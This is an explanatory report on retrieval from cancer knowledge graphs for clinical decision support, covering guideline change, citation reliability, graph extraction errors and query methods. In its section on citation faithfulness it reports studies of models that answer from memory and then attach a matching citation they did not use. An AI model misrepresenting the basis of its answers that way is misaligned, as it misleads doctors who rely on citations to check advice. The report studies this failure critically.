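# Retrieval from Cancer Knowledge Graphs for Clinical Decision Support, and Whether Citations Make Its Answers Trustworthy

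## What these systems are and what a citation is meant to show

Clinical decision support for cancer is software that helps a doctor choose a treatment for a particular patient. One recent kind stores treatment guidelines and trial results as a knowledge graph, a collection of facts joined by labelled links. When a doctor enters a case, the software retrieves the relevant part of the graph. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, then writes a recommendation and cites the guideline or trial so that the doctor can check the advice.

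Such a system raises three questions that have to be answered separately: whether retrieval improves the recommendation, whether the cited source supports it, and whether a citation helps a reader catch errors.

### Why cancer treatment is hard to keep up with

Most US oncologists work from the guidelines of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), a non-profit alliance of cancer centres. Each guideline is built around flowcharts that lead from the diagnosis, through stage, test results and earlier treatment, to a list of options. Kann, Johnson and colleagues (2020), in *Changes in Length and Complexity of Clinical Practice Guidelines in Oncology, 1996-2019*, measured how the guidelines for four common cancers had grown. Between 1996 and 2019, the average guideline went from 26 pages to 198, from 28 references to 856, and from 30 distinct routes through its flowcharts to 111.

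The flowcharts also keep changing. According to NCCN's *Development and Update of Guidelines*, panels review every guideline at least once a year and hold extra meetings when a new trial or drug approval might change practice. There were 91 guidelines by May 2026, and NCCN's *Want to Stay Current on Latest in Cancer Prevention and Treatment?* (2026) reports updates every week. *The lifecycle and evolution of new regimens* lists 50 versions of the multiple myeloma guideline between January 2000 and April 2021. New drug combinations entered that guideline a median of 15 months after the first trial data. A doctor may therefore remember an outdated version, and even the current version may not reflect the latest trial.

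Many newer cancer drugs are matched to a mutation more than to an organ. In June 2022 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved dabrafenib combined with trametinib for solid tumours that carry BRAF V600E, a change in the BRAF gene. The National Cancer Institute calls such treatments "tumor-agnostic" because the site of the tumour is not supposed to matter. However, the approval notice (FDA, 2022) excludes colorectal cancer, which is known to resist drugs that block BRAF. It also restricts the combination to tumours that have spread or that surgeons cannot remove, in patients whose disease progressed after earlier treatment and who have no satisfactory alternative.

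Recommendations also rest on evidence of very unequal strength. NCCN puts a recommendation in category 1 when high-level evidence supports it and at least 85% of the panel agrees. Category 2A needs the same agreement but only lower-level evidence. Category 3 marks major disagreement, and an option needs only a quarter of the votes to be listed there. The large majority of recommendations are 2A. Professional bodies also differ in how soon they endorse a drug. *Association of the European Society for Medical Oncology Magnitude of Clinical Benefit Scale (ESMO-MCBS) Scores with Guideline Recommendations in Breast Cancer* notes that several breast cancer drugs entered the NCCN guideline while their survival data were still immature. The European and American oncology societies (ESMO and ASCO) tend to wait longer before giving their top endorsement.

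### The parts of the system

A language model is a program trained on text that writes answers by predicting what comes next. On its own, it can draw only on its training, which ends at a fixed date. This is a serious handicap in a field whose guidelines change weekly.

Hallucination usually means a false or unfounded statement by a language model, but studies define it differently. Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, tested models on a German guideline for oral cancer. They marked an answer as hallucinated if it contained fabricated information, an invented citation, or a claim that contradicted the reference answer or established medical knowledge. Under that rule, a model that makes nothing up can still count as hallucinating if it repeats an outdated recommendation.

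Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) fetches material from a chosen source and gives it to a language model before the model answers. Vollmer and colleagues built a pipeline that split the guideline into passages of about 400 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and gave the model the five that best matched the question. RAG that fetches passages is called text retrieval.

A knowledge graph stores facts as nodes and labelled links. One link might join a drug to a mutation with the label "indicated for", while another joins the same drug to a cancer with the label "not indicated for". *GAPS* (2025), a benchmark for AI clinicians, uses a graph built from the NCCN lung cancer guideline with two kinds of node, conditions and interventions. Its stored facts carry section and page tags, which record their provenance. Graph retrieval is RAG that fetches nodes, links, paths or summaries from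 a knowledge graph. One advantage is that an exception like the colorectal one has its own link, whereas a passage search might return the approval and miss the exception. The drawback is that clinical graphs still depend heavily on manual curation, as Shi (2025) observes in *Automated Construction of Medical Indicator Knowledge Graphs*.

Clinical decision support predates language models. For earlier systems, engineers and doctors had to work together to translate each guideline into computer rules, which *Status and Recommendations of Technological and Data-Driven Innovations in Cancer Care* describes as harder than the already tedious job of developing the guideline. Tools based on language models have since reached clinics. *Real World Human-LLM Interactions* (Ben Shitrit et al., 2026) names OpenEvidence, which answers doctors' questions from the medical literature.

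### From source document to decision

Chen, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *MED-COPILOT*, describe a research prototype that covers nearly the whole route. They built it for medicine in general, from 118 guidelines of the World Health Organization and 525 of NICE, the English guideline body. For cancer the steps would be the same:

1. A guideline panel or a trial team publishes a document.
2. Software splits the document into units, ideally one recommendation each, and records the provenance of each unit.
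3. A language model or a human curator extracts the entities (drugs, diseases, procedures) and the links between them. This produces the graph.
4. A clinician enters the patient's details, and the software retrieves the matching part of the graph.
5. The language model reads the case and the retrieved material and writes a recommendation.
6. The system attaches a citation that leads back, through the stored provenance, to the document.
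7. The clinician reads the answer, opens the source or doesn't, and decides.

The citation in step 6 names the document from step 1, but the model may have been given only a link or a summary that step 3 produced. Chen and colleagues concede that their graph may omit nuances of the full guideline text. Doctors therefore have good reason to open the guideline, since they can see more there than the model was given. A respected name beside a sentence is a reason to trust the document, but it doesn't show that step 3 extracted the information accurately.

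The stored documents also go out of date. *An Agentic Generative Large Language Model for Treatment Planning of Colorectal Cancer*, published in August 2026, describes a system loaded with Version 4.2025 of the NCCN colon cancer guideline. The system stores the guideline's flowcharts as stepwise rules in tagged passages, without a graph. Its citations can be accurate for Version 4.2025 but out of date for clinical use.

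### Five things a citation might show

Suppose an answer recommends dabrafenib with trametinib and cites the 2022 approval notice. A reader could take that citation as evidence for five claims. Each claim in the table can be false even when the ones above it are true.

| What the citation might show | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| The source exists | The FDA never issued the notice that the answer cites. |
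| The source is relevant | The notice is real but concerns a drug for another disease. |
| The source supports the sentence | The answer promises longer survival; the notice reports only how tumours responded. |
| The model used the source | The sentence matches the notice, but the model wrote it from memory and added the citation afterwards. |
| The claim applies to this patient | The model took the approval from the notice, but the patient has colorectal cancer. |

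Whether a cited source exists is the easiest thing to check, though a dead link is not always a fabricated one, because pages move and disappear. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) treats fabricated links and link rot as separate failures. A system that prints its citations from stored provenance should seldom cite a source that does not exist, since it can point only to documents that somebody loaded. Passing this check proves little, however. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* compared the model's references with PubMed and calls its score an upper bound on reliability, because a flawless reference can still lead to a study irrelevant to the claim.

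A hurried reader is most likely to go wrong by assuming that a relevant source supports the claim. In a case from Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024), GPT-4 with retrieval recommended a starting dose of 360 joules for a monophasic defibrillator, which sends current one way. The cited source discussed only biphasic defibrillators, which send current both ways and need less energy. A reader who glanced at that page would have seen that it discussed defibrillators and might have checked no further. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) scored 14 models separately on working links, relevance and support, and all the leading models did far better on the first two than on support.

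A reader cannot tell from the cited page whether the model used it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of asking for the capital of Germany. A model can answer "Berlin" from its training and then cite whichever retrieved document agrees. The output is identical to that of a model that took the answer from the document. The paper calls this post-rationalization, and detecting it takes an experiment. Khan and Bhuyan (2026) ran one on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*. The model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. They copied four words of that answer into a plot summary of a Batman cartoon and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary instead, although the Ledger article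 was still available.

If the cited source supports an answer, it arguably matters little for that answer whether the model used the source. A doctor who reads the guideline and finds the recommendation there has a sound reason to accept it. But a model that answers from memory will keep recommending the old treatment after the guideline changes, and it may find a passage that looks close enough to cite.

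This property is usually called citation faithfulness, but researchers use the term loosely. Wallat and colleagues require that the source support the statement and also causally affect it. Ben Shitrit and colleagues call a citation faithful when its year, authors and title are correct. Here, citation faithfulness means only that the model used the source to reach its answer, and citation support means that the source contains the claim made in the sentence.

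Whether a recommendation applies depends on the patient as much as on the document. The colorectal exclusion is written in the same paragraph as the approval, but other gaps are not written down. NCCN aims its recommendations at the vast majority of patients in a given situation, and panels may leave out situations they expect in 5% of cases or fewer. The flowchart may have no branch for those patients, and a reader can't tell this from a citation to it, even when the flowchart fully supports the cited claim.

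Success on one test is also poor evidence of success on another. *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) scored 761,495 citations from ten models with web search on whether the source's purpose fitted the question, whether it was a suitable type of source, and whether the answer reported it accurately. Citations that failed all three tests made up 0.42% of the total, exactly the share expected if the failures were unrelated. A closed library of guidelines should remove most unsuitable sources, such as wellness blogs, but it does not make the model report the guidelines accurately.

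Advice can be wrong even when its citation passes all five tests. The source can be mistaken, as Wallat and colleagues point out, and a category 2A recommendation has broad expert agreement but is based on limited data.

### The effect of retrieval and the effect of the citation

Retrieved content changes what the model's answer says, while a printed citation may lead the reader to trust the answer more or check the source. Comparing a cited RAG answer with an uncited answer from a plain model does not separate these two effects.

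Vollmer and colleagues faced this problem in their first round, in late 2025, when 89.3% of answers from the model with guideline access named their sources, compared with 6.0% to 25.3% for the other models. For a second round, they ran each model with and without retrieval, deleted every reference that identified a source, and had experts score the cleaned text. They also asked the experts to guess which answers had used the guideline, and 98.5% of the 1,498 guesses were correct. Some surface cues may have survived the cleaning, and answers based on the guideline may read as more complete. Deleting the citations removed their direct influence but did not hide which answers had used the guideline, so the team based its conclusions about retrieval on measures that did not rely on the experts.

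To isolate the effect of citations, a study needs the reverse design, in which people see the same answers with and without citations. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) came close in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*. In March 2024, ChatGPT-4 answered questions from 303 people recruited online, and the experimenters then added no links, one link or five. Some people got links from a web search on the answer, and others got links meant for other people's questions. Because the links were added afterward, they could not have affected the text, and even the relevant ones were unfaithful, since the model had not used them to write the answer. However, participants asked their own questions, so the groups did not rate identical answers. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, also kept the text constant, showing US adults the same Google AI answers with or without reference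 links, some of them valid and some broken or invented.

Both experiments measured trust among the general public, and in both, citations raised it. A cancer clinic needs to know something more specific, namely whether citations help doctors reject bad advice. Ben Shitrit and colleagues did study physicians with real cases, but they did not vary whether the citations appeared. A direct test would take a fixed set of recommendations, some right and some wrong, and randomly assign oncologists to see them with or without citations. If $A$ is the share of recommendations that the doctors accept, the quantity of interest is

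$$D = (A_{\text{right, cited}} - A_{\text{wrong, cited}}) - (A_{\text{right, uncited}} - A_{\text{wrong, uncited}})$$

A positive $D$ means that citations help doctors tell right answers from wrong ones. If citations raise acceptance of both equally, $D$ is zero, and doctors trust the answers more even though the answers are no more likely to be right.

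## Turning guidelines and trial evidence into a graph

Mistakes made while turning guidelines and trial reports into nodes and links are hard to fix later. If the builder leaves out a condition, a language model that receives only the link cannot restore it, and the link may still cite a real source.

### How a true fact becomes bad advice

Vemurafenib is a pill that blocks the BRAF protein in tumours with a V600 mutation. In an early trial, it shrank tumours in about 81% of patients with BRAF V600E melanoma, and a repeat assessment confirmed the response in about 56%, according to *The role of BRAF V600 mutation in melanoma*. A graph builder might store this as a link from "BRAF V600E" to "vemurafenib" labelled "sensitive to", with the trial as its source.

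About 10% of metastatic colorectal cancers carry the same mutation, according to *Targeted Combination Therapy Approved for BRAF-mutated Metastatic Colorectal Cancer* (2026), from the American Association for Cancer Research. In these patients the drug barely works on its own. *BRAF-Mutated Colorectal Cancer* summarises a trial in 21 previously treated patients, in which only one had a partial response and the median time to progression or death was 2.1 months. Too low a dose is unlikely to explain this, since *The Role of BRAF in Metastatic Colorectal Carcinoma* notes that the investigators used the dose recommended for melanoma. Trials of other BRAF inhibitors alone were also tiny, but had similarly poor results. *BRAFV600E-mutant metastatic NSCLC* lists a response rate of 11% among nine colorectal patients on dabrafenib and no responses among 18 on encorafenib.

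Experiments on colorectal cancer cell lines suggest why. *Targeting BRAF and RAS in Colorectal Cancer* explains that vemurafenib failed to keep the growth signal down in these cells because a surface receptor called EGFR reactivated it within 24 hours. Doctors therefore combine a BRAF inhibitor with a drug that blocks EGFR. The BEACON trial tested one such combination, encorafenib with the EGFR antibody cetuximab, in patients whose disease had progressed after one or two earlier therapies. A record from Genomenon, which curates a database of cancer mutations, gives a response rate of 20% against 2% in the control group, and a median of 4.2 months without progression against 1.5.

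The FDA approved that pair for previously treated patients in April 2020 (Healio, *FDA approves Braftovi with Erbitux for metastatic colorectal cancer subset*, 2020). It has since gone further, granting traditional approval on 24 February 2026 to encorafenib with cetuximab and fluorouracil-based chemotherapy for metastatic colorectal cancer with BRAF V600E (FDA, 2026). In the BREAKWATER trial, previously untreated patients on one version of this combination lived a median of 30.3 months, compared with 15.1 months on chemotherapy with or without bevacizumab.

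A system that retrieves the bare link would recommend vemurafenib alone for a patient with colorectal cancer and cite a real trial with an 81% response rate. A doctor who checked the trial would find that figure, but to spot the error they would have to notice that it came from melanoma patients and know that colorectal tumours respond differently to the drug.

Storing drug classes instead of drugs would not help, because "BRAF inhibitor plus EGFR inhibitor" covers both encorafenib with cetuximab and vemurafenib with cetuximab. The vemurafenib combination produced one response in 27 colorectal cancer patients, according to a record in MGeND, a Japanese database of gene variants.

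A usable record therefore has to hold the drug and its partners, the biomarker (here the mutation), the cancer type, the line of therapy (first treatment, second and so on), the effect, the level of evidence, the source and the version. An ordinary link only joins two nodes, so it can't hold all this. Builders can attach extra fields to the link, or make each recommendation its own node with separate links to its drug, mutation, cancer and source.

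### Curation by experts

CIViC (Clinical Interpretation of Variants in Cancer) is an open database that takes the second route. *Standard operating procedure for curation and clinical interpretation of variants in cancer* (Danos, Krysiak and colleagues, 2019) sets out its rules. A curator reads a paper or conference abstract and writes an "evidence item" with 12 required fields, including the gene, variant, disease and source. For a claim about treatment, the curator also names the drug. If there are several drugs, the curator records whether patients took them together, in sequence or as substitutes.

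Each evidence item may name only one disease, so a paper on two cancers needs two items. This rule is the main protection against the BRAF mistake. The curator then grades the evidence from A (a validated association, such as one behind a regulatory approval) to E (indirect inference). The curator separately rates confidence in that particular finding from one to five stars, so a weak subgroup result in an excellent paper can get one star. Finally, an editor accepts or rejects the item, and curators cannot accept their own work.

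MGeND also displays a copy of CIViC's record for vemurafenib in colorectal cancer. The record describes ten patients, none of whom responded. The table compares this record with the bare link and one way to encode the 2026 approval.

| Field | Bare link | CIViC record, as copied by MGeND | Possible record of the 2026 approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | Vemurafenib | Vemurafenib | Encorafenib, cetuximab and fluorouracil-based chemotherapy |
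| Biomarker | BRAF V600E | BRAF V600 | BRAF V600E, found by an FDA-authorised test |
| Cancer type | Missing | Colorectal cancer | Metastatic colorectal cancer |
| Effect | Sensitive | Resistant | Longer survival than with the control treatment |
| Line of therapy | Missing | Missing | Untreated patients in the trial; no line named in the approval |
| Evidence level | Missing | B, three stars | Phase 3 trial and FDA approval |
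| Source | Melanoma trial | Trial in several BRAF-mutated cancers | FDA notice |
| Version | Missing | Missing | 24 February 2026 |

CIViC has one field for the effect and another for whether the evidence supports that effect. The vemurafenib record contains "Resistance" in the first and "Supports" in the second, meaning that the trial supports the claim of resistance. A program that kept the drug and the word "Supports" but dropped the effect would reverse the finding.

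CIViC also computes a total score for each variant. It multiplies the stars of each evidence item by a weight for its level (10 for A, 5 for B, down to 0.5 for E) and adds up the results. The vemurafenib record contributes 15 points to BRAF V600, just as it would if the drug had worked. The score would be a poor way to rank treatments because, as Danos and colleagues state, it measures how much curation a variant has received and ignores conflicts in the evidence.

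The line of therapy has no separate field. Danos and colleagues tell curators to put it in the written summary of an "assertion", a higher-level record that combines evidence items and can include the NCCN guideline and its version. Genomenon likewise puts "second- or subsequent-line therapy" in the description of its entry on encorafenib and cetuximab. Programs that filter records by field therefore can't use the line of therapy, though a language model can pick it up if it receives the text.

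OncoKB, a database run by Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center, divides drug associations into sensitivity and resistance. Danos and colleagues show how CIViC's categories map onto these. A builder can use this mapping to combine the two databases, but the result will still lack any condition that neither database recorded.

Curation is slow. By 2022 CIViC had more than 300 contributors and covered over 3,200 variants from over 3,100 publications, according to *CIViCdb 2022*. Those publications are a small fraction of the cancer literature. A commercial effort, OncoProAI, maintains a German-language graph by hand and aims to review and add new studies within 14 days. *Explainable AI-Based Semantic Retrieval from an Expert-Curated Oncology Knowledge Graph* (2025) describes a search system that labels each entry with an identifier for the snapshot of the graph it came from, so someone investigating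 a bad answer can find out what the graph contained at the time.

### Extraction from guideline pages

Language models can read a guideline much faster than curators can. *GAPS*, the lung cancer benchmark, fed Version 3.2025 of the NCCN guideline for non-small cell lung cancer through software one page at a time. From each page, the software extracted conditions and interventions and joined them with typed links such as "indication", "contraindication" and "line of therapy". It then merged each new mention with any existing node that seemed to mean the same thing. It put definitions and cautions, with their page tags, in short notes attached to the nodes.

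The graph has only two kinds of node, so a mutation has no type of its own. It presumably becomes part of a condition, such as "BRAF V600E-mutated lung cancer", or goes in a note. This can work within a guideline for one cancer. In a graph that covers several cancers, the merging step becomes risky, because software that treated "BRAF V600E melanoma" and "BRAF V600E colorectal cancer" as near-synonyms would recreate the bare link.

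Working page by page can also separate a recommendation from its exception, which may be in a footnote or on another page. *GAPS* handles this with a second structure outside the graph, a tree of the guideline's headings that preserves cross-references such as "see page" and "see section". A program that uses both structures can get from a recommendation to its exception even if the graph extraction missed the exception.

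The accuracy of the graph's links is unknown, because nobody reported checking a sample of them against the guideline. Clinicians compared the benchmark's automatically written questions with human ones, and five senior experts agreed with 90% of the automated scoring decisions. That agreement is good evidence that the scoring is sound, but it doesn't measure the graph's error rate.

### Growth from published papers

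CancerKG extends automatic construction from one guideline to the research literature. Gubanov, Pyayt and Karolak (2024), in *CancerKG.ORG*, describe a system for colorectal cancer that was under evaluation at Moffitt Cancer Center in Florida. A data scientist starts the graph by hand with 10 to 20 nodes. After that, the graph grows mainly from the tables in published papers:

1. An expert picks one representative table for each topic, such as new therapies or side effects.
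2. Software finds tables with similar wording and trains a classifier on them, which then sorts the rest of the collection by topic.
3. The software turns a table's headings into a small branch, for example "2nd line Treatments" leading to the drug regorafenib.
4. It looks for the place in the graph where the branch fits, first by matching words and then by similarity of meaning.
5. It adds single entries with a confident match automatically. An expert reviews uncertain matches and branches with several layers.

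The expert review preserves some distinctions, such as keeping "pediatric side-effects" separate from side effects in general, even where the symptoms overlap. The regorafenib example is less reassuring, because the branch begins under "2nd line Treatments" and the software then merges the drug into a general node for therapies. Gubanov and colleagues do not explain what happens to "2nd line". The graph is also a hierarchy of topics, so a drug's place under "therapies" shows only that a paper discussed it as a treatment, not whether it worked.

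Gubanov and colleagues state that the system "does not hallucinate". Their evaluation did not test this. Users can ask questions in ordinary language, and a model of their choice (Llama 2, FLAN-T5, GPT-2 or GPT-4) writes a reply alongside any tables that the search finds. The team took 100 real queries from Moffitt's oncologists and data scientists, and two annotators rated each result from 1 to 5 for relevance. The team then calculated normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) over the first ten results. In a common form, with $r_i$ as the relevance of the result in position $i$, this is

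$$\text{NDCG} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i=1}^{10} \frac{r_i}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

where $Z$ is the value that the sum would have if the results were in the best possible order. The measure rewards a system for putting relevant results near the top. Whether a result is true does not enter the formula, so an answer that recommended vemurafenib alone for BRAF-mutated colorectal cancer could earn a 5 for being squarely on topic.

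The paper calls the score "high" without giving a number, and it doesn't report a score for the same models without the graph. It does give figures for sorting tables (about 93% precision for the topic clusters), but a model can still write a false sentence from a correctly sorted table. The design supports the narrower claim that a user who reads a table and ignores the model's reply avoids the risk of the model inventing content, because the table is copied from a paper. To support the broader claim, someone would have to compare the replies with the papers, statement by statement.

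### What extraction gets wrong

The most detailed count of extraction errors comes from a diabetes guideline. *Propagating construction-time knowledge quality into medical question answering* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) used three models (Qwen3-Max, GLM-4-Plus and DeepSeek-V3) to extract facts from the 2024 edition of a Chinese diabetes guideline. Experts checked 1,888 of the facts and found 859 wrong. That proportion is not the error rate of the whole extraction, because the team deliberately sampled different kinds of facts. The weighted error rates are also high. Among the facts that best fitted the graph's rules about which kinds of things can be linked, only 47.6% were correct.

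Most of the errors (500) contradicted the guideline passage or had no support in it. Another 181 had the wrong entity or entity boundary, 93 had an imprecise link label, and 28 had a link pointing the wrong way.

In the remaining 57, the guideline gave advice for a particular disease stage, patient group or treatment setting, and the model stored it as true for everyone, the same mistake as with BRAF. These errors were only 6.6% of the total, but they are probably among the hardest to catch, because the cited passage does contain the advice and the reader has to notice that the graph left out its condition.

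Preparing the text can cause these losses before a model reads it. Hu and colleagues' software removes headers, footers, references and captions, and splits passages longer than 500 characters at sentence boundaries. It would delete a footnote that it mistook for a footer. It could also separate a recommendation from an exclusion in the next sentence, and a model that read the two separately would have no reason to connect them.

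Automatic checks catch only some of the wrong facts. "Vemurafenib treats colorectal cancer" is a well-formed link between a drug and a disease, so a check on form will pass it. Comparing several models catches more, but it would miss 82 of the 859 wrong facts because all three models had extracted them.

Small error rates also add up when an answer needs several links. Suppose it takes one link from the mutation to encorafenib, another to its partner cetuximab, a third to colorectal cancer and a fourth to the line of therapy. If each link is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance that the whole path is right is

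$$0.95^4 \approx 0.81$$

Errors from the same page or the same model are unlikely to be independent. At this error rate, a real path should be right between 80% of the time, if errors never overlap, and 95% of the time, if they always occur together. Independence is therefore close to the worst case. At the 47.6% that Hu and colleagues measured, four independent links would all be right about 5% of the time. Storing a recommendation as one complete record avoids some of this multiplication because the software doesn't have to assemble the conditions from separate links, but every field still has to be correct.

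### Carrying doubts into the answer

Builders usually deal with doubtful facts by deleting them, which also throws away correct ones. Hu and colleagues keep most of them and store a quality score with each. For a fact $t$, the score is

$$Q(t) = 0.3\,S(t) + 0.7\,E(t)$$

where $S$ measures how well the fact fits the graph's rules, and $E$ combines agreement between models, the number of passages that contain the fact, and human review. Human review counts for half of $E$ when it is available. Facts that score at least 0.85 go into a "core" tier, those from 0.70 up to 0.85 into an "extended" tier, and the rest into an "exploratory" tier.

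The score affects the answer in two ways. The search ranks facts by quality (weighted 40%) and relevance to the question (60%). The model is also prompted to rely mainly on core facts and not to present exploratory ones as settled, with stricter limits for doses and contraindications.

In a sample of 300 facts from the original guidelines, about 94% of the core facts were correct, compared with 78% of the extended facts. The score was less reliable on the new edition, where it ranked a randomly chosen correct fact above a randomly chosen incorrect one about 75% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

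The team then tested GLM-4-Plus on 301 questions. The model left out required knowledge in 16.3% of its answers without retrieval and in 5.3% with the full system. Most of that gain came from retrieving from the graph and the guideline text, which cut omissions to 8.3%. Ranking by quality reduced them further, to 5.0%. Telling the model about the tiers then lowered the share of answers that contradicted the guideline from 4.7% to 2.7%, a difference that could be due to chance.

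The test also favored the system. The team wrote the questions from paths in the graph, so the needed facts were always there, and GLM-4-Plus helped extract the facts, wrote the answers and judged them. Two diabetes specialists, who did not know which system had produced each answer, rated the full system 4.68 out of 5 and the version without retrieval 4.21, but they did not rate a version without the quality score. Nobody has yet shown that the method works for cancer guidelines.

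Giving the model access to the original text is a simpler measure and may do more about lost conditions, since extraction then doesn't have to preserve every qualification. Hu and colleagues' system retrieves guideline passages along with the graph's facts. When asked which drugs patients with high uric acid should use with caution, the system drew the drugs from the graph. The retrieved passage added that advice to be cautious in these patients is different from a contraindication in patients with gout.

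### What the graph does not contain

A graph can also fail by having nothing to retrieve. Williams (2026), in *Faithful by Design*, encountered this problem in July 2026 while building a system to summarise clinical trials. The system used the PubMed Knowledge Graph, which software built by tagging the drugs, diseases and genes in published abstracts. Williams first looked up each trial's drugs and diseases in the graph. Trastuzumab, a standard breast cancer drug, returned two abstracts, while pembrolizumab and bevacizumab, two of the most widely used cancer drugs, returned none.

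The graph had drug or disease tags for only 56.8% of the collection's 13,746 trial-linked abstracts. Williams attributes the gaps to the graph stopping at December 2020 and to tagging software that handles variations between brand and generic names poorly. The cut-off date alone cannot explain the two missing drugs, since doctors had been using both for years by 2020. Many of the gaps probably come from the naming problem, which a newer copy of the graph would not fix. Williams switched to searching mainly by text similarity, with a graph match only raising an abstract's rank.

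Keeping a graph current is an expense on top of building it. Conventional medical knowledge stores are often static and very costly to update or extend, according to *Recent Advances in Leveraging AI for Scalable and Extensible Biomedical Knowledge Management* (Zhang, Idnay and Weng, 2026). A graph loaded before February 2026 would lack the current colorectal approval, and an unmaintained graph will keep supplying outdated or retracted findings.

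An empty search result may mean that no trial exists, that the trial is newer than the graph, or that the graph lists the drug under another name. Neither the model nor the doctor can distinguish these cases unless the software reports what the graph covers.

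## Finding the part of the graph that fits a patient

Even an accurate graph is no help if the search returns the wrong part of it. The search starts from a patient's record, which doctors write for each other and which rarely uses the graph's terms.

### From patient record to query

Graph-based systems usually link a patient's record to standard terms before they search, according to *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare*. If the notes read "adenocarcinoma of the sigmoid colon, liver metastases, BRAF p.V600E, progressed on FOLFOX", the software first extracts the cancer type, its spread, the mutation and the earlier treatment (FOLFOX, a chemotherapy combination). It then changes "adenocarcinoma of the sigmoid colon" to "colorectal cancer" and "p.V600E" to "V600E". Chen and colleagues link the terms in their guideline graph to public vocabularies, including SNOMED-CT for clinical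 terms, ICD-10 for diseases and ATC for drugs. If the software links the patient's terms to the same codes, it can match them to the graph even when the wording differs.

Sometimes the patient's record lacks a fact that the search needs. For example, a doctor needs a tumour's BRAF and RAS results before recommending a drug that blocks EGFR, so if nobody has tested for these mutations, the system should request the test. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes 348 questions of this kind in a cancer benchmark and reports results for nine models released between June 2025 and April 2026, all run without retrieval. When they should have stopped, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview recommended an action three to five times as often as the other seven models, and they did not score higher overall.

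Retrieval would not necessarily prevent this. A search often treats an empty field as "any value", so if the patient's BRAF status is missing, it would return recommendations for every status. A safer system lists the facts needed for each cancer type and does not search until someone supplies them.

### One patient, five findings

Suppose a small graph stores each finding as its own node, with links to the drugs, the mutation and the cancer type. It contains five findings about BRAF:

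| Drugs | Mutation | Cancer type | Earlier treatment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encorafenib, cetuximab | BRAF V600E | Colorectal cancer | Yes | Approved |
| Encorafenib, cetuximab, fluorouracil-based chemotherapy | BRAF V600E | Colorectal cancer | None (in the trial) | Approved |
| Vemurafenib | BRAF V600E | Melanoma | Not recorded | Sensitive |
| Vemurafenib | BRAF V600 | Colorectal cancer | Not recorded | Resistant |
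| Dabrafenib, trametinib | BRAF V600E | Solid tumour | Yes | Approved, except for colorectal cancer |

The correct path runs from BRAF V600E to the finding for previously treated colorectal cancer. That finding links to encorafenib and cetuximab and to its source, the FDA's 2020 approval.

If the software ignores the cancer type, three findings match the patient: those for encorafenib with cetuximab, dabrafenib with trametinib, and vemurafenib alone. Vemurafenib's response rate in melanoma is far higher than that of encorafenib with cetuximab in colorectal cancer, so a model that compared response rates would rank vemurafenib first, even though it barely works in this patient.

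Linking the cancer to the wrong term can be worse. If the software links the patient's tumour to "solid tumour", an exact search returns only dabrafenib with trametinib and misses the correct option. The citation would lead to a real FDA notice, but that notice excludes colorectal cancer, and a search for approved drugs won't fetch the exclusion if the graph stores it as a separate "not indicated for" link.

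### Writing a database query

Graph databases such as Neo4j accept queries in a language called Cypher. A language model receives the clinical question and a list of the graph's node and link types, and writes the query. The database runs it, and the software adds the matching records to the prompt for the final answer. For this patient, a correct query might be:

```
MATCH (f:Finding)-[:MUTATION]->({name: "BRAF V600E"}),
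      (f)-[:CANCER]->({name: "Colorectal cancer"}),
      (f)-[:DRUG]->(drug)
WHERE f.earlier_treatment IS NULL
   OR f.earlier_treatment = "yes"
RETURN f.result, f.source, collect(drug.name)
```

This query returns only encorafenib with cetuximab. It misses the warning that colorectal cancer resists vemurafenib, because the builder filed that finding under "BRAF V600" and the query requires an exact match.

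If the model omits the second line, the query still runs and returns the three findings above. *Achieving Precise Text-To-Cypher Via Grounded Knowledge Graph Data Generation* (2026) argues that a query that runs has effectively no syntax errors and no mismatches with the graph's structure. An omitted condition is neither kind of error, so running the query does not reveal it.

*CypherGuard* (2026) found that far more queries ran than were correct on general graphs about subjects such as films and basketball. About 94% of GPT-5.4-mini's queries ran without an error, but even Claude Sonnet 4.6, which did better, was only about 72% accurate. Correcting Sonnet's queries against the database raised its accuracy to 94.7%. Such a check can catch a misspelt drug or a link type that the graph doesn't have. It would have more trouble catching the missing cancer type, unless it also compared the query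 with the patient's record.

### Searching by similarity

Vector search does not depend on a well-written query. Software turns each node into a vector, a list of numbers, in such a way that related nodes get similar vectors. It usually measures how close two vectors $a$ and $b$ are by the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

A value of 1 means that they point in the same direction, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

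Song, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Graph retrieval augmented large language models*, compared vector search with Cypher on a graph of rare genetic diseases that affect the face. Their vector search extracts the medical terms from the question and adds them to the graph as a node. It then finds the existing nodes with the highest cosine similarity to this node, and passes those nodes and their direct neighbours to the language model.

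The eight models tested, which included GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, have all long since been superseded. On 100 published cases without answer options, they averaged 54.6% without retrieval, 75.7% with Cypher and 87.7% with vector search. Most of the difference between the two searches comes from Gemini Pro, which could hardly write Cypher and scored 1.2% with it, compared with 25.2% without retrieval. Excluding Gemini Pro, the averages are 86.3% for Cypher and 87.9% for vector search.

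Vector search had a clearer lead, 65.6% to 55.1%, on 100 cases from a separate database that the graph did not cover, again excluding Gemini Pro. Vector search can return something close when nothing matches exactly.

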